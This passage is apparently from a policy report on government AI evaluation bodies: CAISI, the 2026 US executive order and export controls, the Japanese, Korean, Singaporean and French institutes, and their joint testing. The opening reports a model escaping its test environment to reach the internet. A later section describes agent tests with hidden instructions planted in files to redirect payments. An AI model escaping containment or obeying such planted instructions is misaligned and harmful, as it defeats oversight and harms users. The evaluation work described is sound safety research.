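The assessment is useful for safety. According to Khanna, the same model escaped a test environment in August during someone else's evaluation and reached the open internet. The assessment also has commercial value for American developers, because it gives companies choosing between a Chinese and an American model an official reason to avoid the Chinese one. Khanna's letter mentions estimates that China is only three to six months behind in capabilities, and buyers may care more about security when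 the gap is that small.

The finding alone does not show that Kimi K3 is more dangerous than its American rivals, because it concerns attempts rather than successes. A fair comparison would need the same tests on American models with their usual safeguards on. CAISI could run those tests but might not be allowed to publish the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. The Kimi K3 assessment came out the following month, so the pause either did not cover Chinese models or had exceptions. If CAISI publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American models, readers will get a lopsided picture even if every test is sound.

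The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish evaluations where appropriate. Such tests have little to do with safety in the institutes' usual sense. Khanna, an opposition politician, complains that CAISI has reportedly left the results out of its latest publications. His complaint suggests that this part of the remit has support in both parties.

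### The executive order of June 2026

For a year after the renaming, CAISI was the obvious place in the American government to test a new model. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the main decisions to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) to set up two things within 60 days.

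The first is a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides which models qualify. The second is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development will count as covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together so that, for example, operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences early.

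The executive order does not mention CAISI. It requires consultation with the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), this requirement was added after a May draft that left Commerce out of the consultation. That draft also allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

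The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role in both helping to set the standard and deciding whether a model meets it, which leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already hold security clearances and do not depend on developers' money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because at present nobody can say why one hospital or bank qualifies and another does not. Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the choice of partners. A published cyber benchmark might show attackers which weaknesses the NSA knows about, but it is hard to see what they would learn from general criteria for partners.

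The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

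Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recalls that some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines. The order rules this out by providing that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. However, that clause applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the existing legal powers of federal departments. One department used such a power ten days later.

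### How export controls came to work like a licence

On 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards to find unknown software vulnerabilities and produce working attack code. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

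The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. It can tell a single company in confidence that a particular export now needs a licence, without making a general rule. This is quick and involves few people. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required.

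This use of export controls is legally doubtful. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a chatbot user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry has relied.

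Commerce could reply that access would amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The argument is serious, since Anthropic itself has warned about distillation by Chinese laboratories. But the Harvard Law Review compares it with ordinary software. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

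The letter also relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence that covers a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those countries, but finds no precedent for extending the rule to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

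Lutnick relaxed the controls before a court had ruled. On 26 June a second letter allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5. The letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick later withdrew the controls on both models, in an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The court may therefore never decide whether access is an export.

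The government kept much of its influence after the controls ended. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations a model with strong hacking abilities to use for defence. Anthropic used to choose the members, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the government had to approve both membership lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter disputed this.

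Developers had already seen from the June letter what could happen, so a licensing law was unnecessary. Even if a court eventually found such a letter unlawful, the company would have lost weeks of sales, and few companies would take that risk over a list of partners. On 26 June, the day of the second letter, another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group known to the government. It called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. Axios wrote that Lutnick's controls had effectively created a licensing regime. That describes the effect fairly, though a normal licence has published conditions and a route of appeal.

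### Who reviews new models in late 2026

Several offices now have a part in reviewing a new American model, and their roles rest on different kinds of authority.

| Body | Role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered" and helps design the classified tests | June 2026 executive order |
| Treasury and CISA | Help design the tests and the voluntary framework | June 2026 executive order |
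| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on the framework, and its head has a say in running CAISI | Executive order and an invitation from Lutnick |
| CAISI | Runs unclassified evaluations and makes agreements with developers | Decision of the commerce secretary |
| BIS | Can require export licences, though its power over access to models is disputed | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
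| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy and tells developers to report incidents | Announcement by the president |

On paper, the intelligence side of the government makes the most important decision, and it can test a covered model only if the developer agrees. In practice, developers also have to satisfy the White House. The September request about British testers came from the National Cyber Director's office and had nothing to do with whether a model was above the NSA's threshold.

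CAISI was poorly placed to defend its role. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was removed as its leader after four days. Khanna says many people attribute this to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director while continuing to run NIST. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* adds that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

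In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

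Closer contact could give CAISI's results more weight, since the people who decide on a release would hear them directly, but it also makes the results easier to influence. That risk is greater under an informal arrangement than under a formal transfer, because outsiders cannot easily tell who gave an instruction or whether a political adviser saw a test report before its authors had finished it.

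The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies among those the task force is supposed to consult. By mid-October it had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's 120-day period should end around February 2027.

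The task force may not settle the rivalries among its members and their colleagues. Axios reported in June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Both men were still involved in October, one on the task force and the other as a manager of CAISI's staff.

### What Congress could add

Congress could give these arrangements a firmer basis. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in June 2026, would authorise BIS to control remote access to items under the export rules. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks this power today. The bill would expand BIS's powers but not CAISI's, so the government could restrict who uses a model but would gain no new right to test one.

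A bipartisan discussion draft from the same period, an early step before a formal bill, is broader. It would create a federal framework for governing AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Even a short statute could make a large difference to CAISI. If Congress fixed its tasks, its director's term and a duty to publish, the White House could not change them on its own. Compulsory testing would be a bigger step. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so developers could not sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days, nor could the public if officials never tested it. A testing law could give both groups rights they could enforce. It would also give developers a legal duty to object to, which may be one reason the administration, which already gets much of what it wants informally, has not asked for such a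 law.

### Whether the change weakened safety work

Not all opinions of the 2025 change were negative. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. In support of this view, CAISI stayed in NIST, kept its voluntary agreements and continued testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

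The new remit arguably also made testing more useful. A government will ignore even an excellent report on a risk it doesn't care about, and this administration clearly cares about cyberattacks and China. When it heard in June that someone could turn Anthropic's models into hacking tools, it acted within days. The British institute has no minister who could have done the same, whatever its tests find.

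But that episode supports the argument less than it appears to. The warning that reached the Treasury reportedly came from a company rather than a CAISI evaluation, and the government responded under an export law that has little to do with testing. So the government was willing to act, but there is no sign that CAISI's findings led it to. Some risks also have no powerful group pressing for action on them, such as bias, or a model that deceives its developer in ways no foreign rival can exploit. Under its present remit, CAISI could investigate that kind of deception only by presenting it as a security problem.

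The stronger evidence of damage comes from 2026, when CAISI lost two leaders in four months, had to pause its reports and lost the main decisions to the NSA. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head. The six tasks of 2025 did not lead to any of this and would have allowed a well-staffed and independent testing body. The priorities changed with the new name, but the later loss of leaders, publications and independence probably did more harm to safety work. That loss was possible because CAISI had no law of its own to protect it.

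## Four other national models: Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France

South Korea's AI institute has its own article in a statute, a protection the American institute lacks, but in September 2026 it had only six people to evaluate models. No law lets the institutes of South Korea, Japan, Singapore or France compel a developer to hand over a model, so all four depend on agreements and on models whose weights anyone can download. They differ more in whom they work for than in how they get access to models.

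### Japan: guidance for companies

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) belongs to no single ministry. J-AISI (2026) lists 12 participating ministries and agencies, including those for defence, health and agriculture, and five technical organisations, such as the research institute RIKEN. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's director assesses individual projects. The secretariat is still in IPA, the agency where the government founded it. The July 2026 presentation mostly calls IPA the Innovation Platform Agency instead of its earlier name, the Information-technology Promotion Agency.

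This gives the institute contacts across the government but makes it slow. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls it "a virtual organization" whose partners have different rules for handling information, and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. Restrictions on civil service pay and conditions also make it hard to hire AI specialists. In December 2025 the cabinet decided to double the institute's staff immediately, but this had apparently made little difference by March 2026, when the institute had about 30 staff, some of them part-time.

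The executive director of Japan's AI Safety Institute, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo. Critics of the early institutes worried about their closeness to industry, and her job at Sompo raises the same concern. But Sompo does not develop frontier models, so the conflict of interest is milder than it would be if she worked for an AI company.

J-AISI mostly produces guidance for businesses, including guides to evaluating AI systems, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), data quality and handling incidents. It and the economy ministry also run the group that updates Japan's AI guidelines for business, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026. Companies found the institute's guides hard to apply because someone first had to turn general advice into test questions and datasets. In September 2025 the institute therefore released a free tool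 with the tests and data built in, and about ten companies joined a task force to discuss what it should do next.

Some of J-AISI's work is closer to business advice than to safety research. A guide from March 2026 explains how to create the post of chief AI officer, whose job includes getting the best return on a company's AI as well as controlling its risks. More than 30 organisations take part in working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and the certification of AI systems. J-AISI says it wants to "drive innovation in the use of AI", and its definition of safety includes fairness, privacy and transparency. It covers a much wider subject than the British institute does, with far fewer people.

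The institute has done much less testing of the most advanced models. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but in March 2026 it was still planning to develop the ability to evaluate AI in-house. It intended to build an environment for third-party tests, then use it to study how people could misuse frontier models. By July it had replaced its six teams with three, one of them for evaluation and research, which suggests that the government wants it to do more than issue guidance. Its international work was already well developed. J-AISI's staff hold posts in the committees that write international AI standards, and its first technical workshop with the Korean institute, in October 2026, brought together 30 people, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

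Japan's AI law, in full force since 1 September 2025, gives J-AISI little to enforce. Its title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article mainly about South Korea, cites it as an example of "soft law", which works through government guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. Article 16, the part most relevant to J-AISI, lets the government investigate problems such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. The institute plans to give technical support to these investigations and to supply information that helps keep high-risk AI products off the market.

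A company that ignores the institute's advice therefore risks bad publicity more than a fine. However, several of the 12 ministries regulate industries, such as healthcare and transport. If one of them wrote a J-AISI guide into its rules, companies in the industry it regulates would have to follow the guide, even though the institute itself cannot require them to.

### South Korea: the institute and the ministry

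South Korea founded its institute in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The Act, which some translators call the Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to all sectors and to foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users.

The Act is meant to protect people's rights and strengthen national competitiveness, according to its opening article in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). In the list of articles published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the chapter on AI technology and industry has 17 articles, compared with ten in the chapter on ethics and trustworthiness. The 17 include articles on data centres, start-ups and help with the cost of using AI products.

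Nearly all of the Act's authority goes to the science ministry, which also promotes the industry. This table shows the division.

| Article | What it provides for | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Research on AI safety risks, evaluation and cooperation | The institute |
| 32 | Developers of the largest systems must assess and reduce risks, and submit the results | The ministry receives them |
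| 33 | Confirmation, on request, of whether a system counts as "high-impact" | The ministry |
| 40 | Investigations, including on-site inspections, demands for data and corrective orders | The ministry |
| 43 | Fines of up to 30 million won | The ministry |

The institute has a legal basis but no authority over companies. Article 39 deals with delegating authority and entrusting tasks, so the ministry may be able to delegate some technical work to the institute. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, proposes amending Article 12 to let the institute evaluate systems after deployment, monitor failures and publish its findings. The institute already tests models that are on the market, but only by agreement or when the weights are public, so a legal mandate would matter most when a company refused.

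"High-impact" systems are those that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, medical devices, hiring and lending. Their operators need a risk management plan, human oversight and a way to explain results. Article 32 sets a separate safety duty for the most powerful systems. Digital Today reports that this duty covers a system only if it uses state-of-the-art technology, poses a risk of broad and serious harm to fundamental rights, and took at least 10^26 floating-point operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold.

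ITIF wanted to drop computing power as a criterion, arguing that it predicts risk poorly. The other conditions partly address this objection, since they exempt large but harmless systems. But a dangerous system trained with less computation than South Korea's threshold falls outside Article 32 altogether, whereas the European Commission can designate a model below its own threshold.

South Korea's fines are small. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, 30 million won was worth about $20,700, while the EU's ceiling for a model provider is at least €15 million. The Korean ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeying a corrective order. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists refusing an inspection. Neither source lists neglect of the safety duties,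 so the ministry would apparently have to order the company to comply and could fine it only if it disobeyed. A large developer could easily afford the fine, though it would probably want to avoid an open dispute with the government of a country where it sells its products.

Even these fines are on hold until at least 22 January 2027, because the Ministry of Science and ICT promised in November 2025 a grace period of at least one year. The duties already apply, but Digital Today reports that the ministry plans to investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations. EU lawmakers wrote their one-year delay for model providers into the AI Act, whereas the Korean delay is the ministry's own decision, which it could presumably extend.

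It has softened the law in other ways too. Park, a law professor in Seoul, argues that the ministry changed the logic of the Act through detailed rules instead of asking parliament to amend it. The Act originally aimed to protect people affected by AI from the companies that develop and use it. Under the rules, companies mostly have duties towards "users", which can include other companies. For example, if a hospital buys a diagnostic system, the developer has to protect the hospital, even though the hospital has much control over the system and the patient bears the risk. Park thinks the rules narrowed the Act but put responsibility in the wrong place. The criticism is more credible because the ministry helped fund the research.

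### What the Korean institute can test

South Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications under the science ministry. It evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). For most of them, it has published only the model's name and the kinds of tests used. Its first detailed report, released in June 2026, covers a joint test of AI agents with Singapore but does not name the models.

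The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, now plans to publish as much as possible unless the company refuses. That is better than a bare list, but the companies with the worst results have the most reason to refuse. South Korea also has its own reason to withhold details. People in the industry told 이 that detailed results would have exposed the gap between Korean foundation models and the leading foreign ones. The ministry runs a project to develop Korean foundation models, so it is responsible for promoting some of the models that its own institute tests.

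In spring 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed agreements with the ministry, and OpenAI signed one with the institute itself. The agreements cover evaluation methods, tests in Korean and attempts to break AI agents' safeguards. Anthropic also agreed to share information about cyber threats. Tests in Korean are probably the institute's most distinctive contribution, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The agreements, as described, do not promise access to every model before release.

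Even with such access, the institute would have too few evaluators to make much use of it. 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compares its six evaluators with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The comparison exaggerates the gap with Britain, because J-AISI gives 200 as the British institute's entire staff, but six is still very few. The 42 evaluations work out at between two and three a month, which leaves little time for anything beyond standard tests unless other organisations did much of the work.

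Funding for AI safety is also limited. 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget contains 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, less than 0.5% of the more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure. A member of the governing party asked whether the government was only pressing the accelerator, and the ministry promised a safety plan for December 2026.

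Work on high-impact systems is also thinly staffed. NIA, a separate agency for the digital society, has assigned eight employees to it. *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* (최, 2026) reports that all eight have other duties and that the agency plans for this work to take about 30% of their time. If that figure applies to each of them, hiring, lending, medicine and education together get the equivalent of two to three full-time posts. NIA's head told parliament that the agency would consider adding staff.

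NIA also houses the AI Policy Center, which opened on 30 June 2026 to help with policy, legislation and research on the effects of AI (강, 2026, *인공지능정책센터 출범…AI 정책·기술 지원 맡는다*). This leaves the safety institute with a fairly narrow remit of testing, research and international cooperation. But South Korea has kept all these tasks under one ministry, so the narrow remit has not made the institute independent of the government's industrial policy.

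Parliament may still change the law. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members introduced nine bills to amend it (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). One would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents are allowed to do. Another would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, a class similar to the EU's models with systemic risk. The president's AI council decided in November to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defence and security, which the Act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*). Whatever parliament passes, six evaluators will not be enough to test the designated models.

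### Singapore: tests for companies that use AI

In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The centre had started in 2022 with about $37 million and worked on technologies that make data and digital services more trustworthy. A few months after the designation, Araujo and colleagues could not yet tell whether the new title had changed the centre's work. By 2026 it was taking part in international testing, as the joint report with South Korea shows.

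Singapore is better known for its testing software, although this comes mostly from IMDA, the government's media and digital authority, and a foundation linked to it. IMDA introduced AI Verify in 2022. Companies use it to run technical tests on their own AI systems, document how they manage them, and produce a report they can show to customers. Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, tests applications built on language models using standard benchmarks and red teaming. In 2025 a pilot scheme brought companies that had deployed generative AI together with specialist testing firms.

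This approach avoids the problem of access, because the company tests its own product or hires someone to do it. It also partly answers the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about testing models in isolation. A bank's chatbot can fail because of the documents the bank connected to it, and a test of the underlying model would miss that. The weakness is that the company chooses what to test and sees the results first. If they are bad, it can fix the product or release it anyway without disclosing them.

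Singapore has no general AI law. It adapts its requirements to each sector and use, and Park quotes the national strategy's example that AI in a video game needs different treatment from AI that helps to select job applicants. The institute can give regulators evidence and methods, but only the regulators can give companies orders. Singapore is a small country with little leverage over foreign developers, so it probably makes sense to concentrate on the companies that use their models. It already regulates many of those companies.

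As part of its research work, Singapore runs a red-teaming challenge for participants from several countries. J-AISI brought private Japanese security companies to the January 2026 session so that they could learn the methods and use them in Japan.

### France: evaluation without enforcement

The French government announced its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted an AI summit in Paris. The initials stand for a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, but the government created no new legal entity. INESIA connects four existing bodies:

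- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and product testing
- PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms for regulators

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, leads the network with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Araujo and colleagues expected France to take an interest in innovation, and the economy ministry's role partly supports this, but the other leader is a security body. France also put "security" in its institute's name two weeks before Britain did.

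A network like this is cheap and quick to set up, and the staff keep their laboratories and careers. But each member has its own work and superiors. J-AISI's complaints about differing information rules and slow decisions could easily apply to INESIA too, although four members should be easier to coordinate than 17.

EU law limits what the French state can do with INESIA's test results. Because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, France cannot fine a provider or order it to change a model, even if the provider is based in Paris, as Mistral AI is. INESIA can test a Mistral model with the company's consent or after Mistral has published the weights. If it found a serious risk, the government could tell the Commission and raise the matter in the AI Board, but the Commission would decide whether to act.

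National authorities still supervise most AI systems, including those in medical devices and other regulated products, where LNE's experience is most useful. An authority that suspects a product is unsafe needs someone to measure its error rate in a way that would stand up in court. ANSSI could provide similar evidence on the cybersecurity of systems in critical infrastructure. Even when the AI Office supervises a system, technical evidence from INESIA could strengthen a French request for action. But in June 2026 France had only a legislative proposal for its AI Act authorities, so the bodies that most need INESIA's help may not have been ready to use it.

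The AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, so France can test and restrict them without EU approval. This helps to explain why a defence secretariat leads the institute. France also represents itself abroad. J-AISI's list of the International Network's members in July 2026 includes both France and the EU, although only the EU can enforce rules on the models that the network discusses.

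### Canada and India

Canada set aside C$50 million for AI safety in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, and opened its institute that November. Two months later its general AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, so the institute lacked a law that might have used its findings. Park notes that South Korean lawmakers borrowed the term "high-impact AI" from the bill. India announced an institute in January 2025 that spreads its work over universities and other partners. In guidelines of November 2025, its government concluded that existing laws and sector regulators were enough for the time being. Araujo and colleagues had observed in 2024 that discussion of AI in India centred on its effects on fields such as health, education and agriculture. India hosted the International Network's meeting in February 2026, but it is not among the ten members on J-AISI's July list.

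## The International Network: where the two kinds of body meet

The European AI Office and the national institutes meet in the International Network, a group with no founding treaty and no power over companies or its own members. The network mostly compares ways of testing AI models. Governments find testing methods easier to agree on than rules, but even tests of the same model can produce different results.

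### From Seoul to San Diego

Governments agreed on the plan at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The signatories of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The Atlantic Council notes that the EU and the United States had already announced in April that the AI Office and the American institute would develop tools together.

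The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. Kenya joined without having signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed but did not become members, so they are represented only through the EU.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, cite a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus" of priorities. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new name also left out "institutes", so it fits the AI Office better.

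The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* justified the work mainly by the need for public trust, which would encourage AI adoption and create jobs. The American aims were more political. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the network to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

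The network's first guidance, completed in July 2026, gives a better idea of what changed than the name does. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers tests that software grades automatically, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, all of which a safety institute needs. But the guidance is for new outside evaluators, who will probably start with automated tests, and UK AISI promises more work on agents in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The narrow scope may therefore reflect the order in which the work is being done more than a loss of interest in safety.

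### Three institutes, one model, different scores

Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. This table shows two of their results, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
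|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

An F1 score falls both when answers include wrong material and when they leave out right material.

The institutes shared their code and logs to find out why the mathematics scores differed. They traced the difference to how their software extracted answers from the model's output and to the limits they set on the length of its reasoning. Once they had dealt with both, the scores nearly matched.

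The gap in reading comprehension scores came from different prompting, not from a mistake. The American institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it only basic instructions. The American score is closer to what the model can do, and the others are closer to what an ordinary user might get. A regulator applying a threshold would have to decide in advance which of these to measure.

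A second exercise, in early 2025, tested the safeguards of chat models in several languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages (2026)* is the full report.

### The test of AI agents in 2025

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the network's largest up to that point. Every member except the United States took part, though they used some test code that CAISI had written. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) is the full report.

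Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents had simulated tools and three kinds of task:

- harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport
- harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else
- harmless requests that were vague or had a hidden risk, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contained a password

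The agents did 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Singapore ran the main tests, and the participants translated the material and marked the results by hand. France and South Korea also ran their own variations.

The report does not name the models. Model A, a large closed-weight model, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, averaging 46%. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. Performance was slightly better in English overall, but not for every model or type of task.

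An agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless request, or by being unable to carry one out. A lack of ability could also make a model look safe. The Canadian team found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were too weak in Farsi to follow them. The team expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Two other language models, C and D, also judged the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, Model C disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases and Model D in 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the human markers. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute with no speakers of a language can't rely on software alone for the marking.

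Britain led the second part, on cyberattacks. The British institute, the AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on 119 hacking exercises from two public benchmarks. In each exercise the agent had to find a hidden piece of text. The testers then changed one setting at a time, such as the agent's tools, its instructions or the randomness of its output.

Most of these changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely increased successes. Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's on one benchmark. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, causing four of ten attempts to fail.

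The exercise supports only cautious comparisons. In the first part, the main results came from a single run for each model and language, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. The report also gives two different figures for Model A's pass rate in English, 57% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter.

The second part contains a more serious inconsistency. The detailed analysis found that more randomness made Model E worse and hardly affected Model F, but the list of key findings reverses the two models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the report, repeats the reversed version. Someone probably swapped the labels. The error does little harm in a study of methods, but it would be embarrassing in a case against a company.

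### A regulator among research bodies

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined the roles of all ten members in the three published joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya designed tasks but has no documented role in running models. The AI Office ran tests that others had designed. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office as contributing "deep technical expertise".

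The European AI Office, the member with the most authority over companies, apparently had little say in designing the tests. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work. The Office was also only about a year old and may have wanted practice more than control.

Differences in mandate matter most once a test is finished. After a bad result, the Commission could demand changes to a model, while an institute could only give advice. CAISI, which is supposed to resist burdensome foreign rules, has a reason to oppose any common view on when a result should count against a model. The network avoids the problem by leaving the interpretation of results out of the scope of its guidance.

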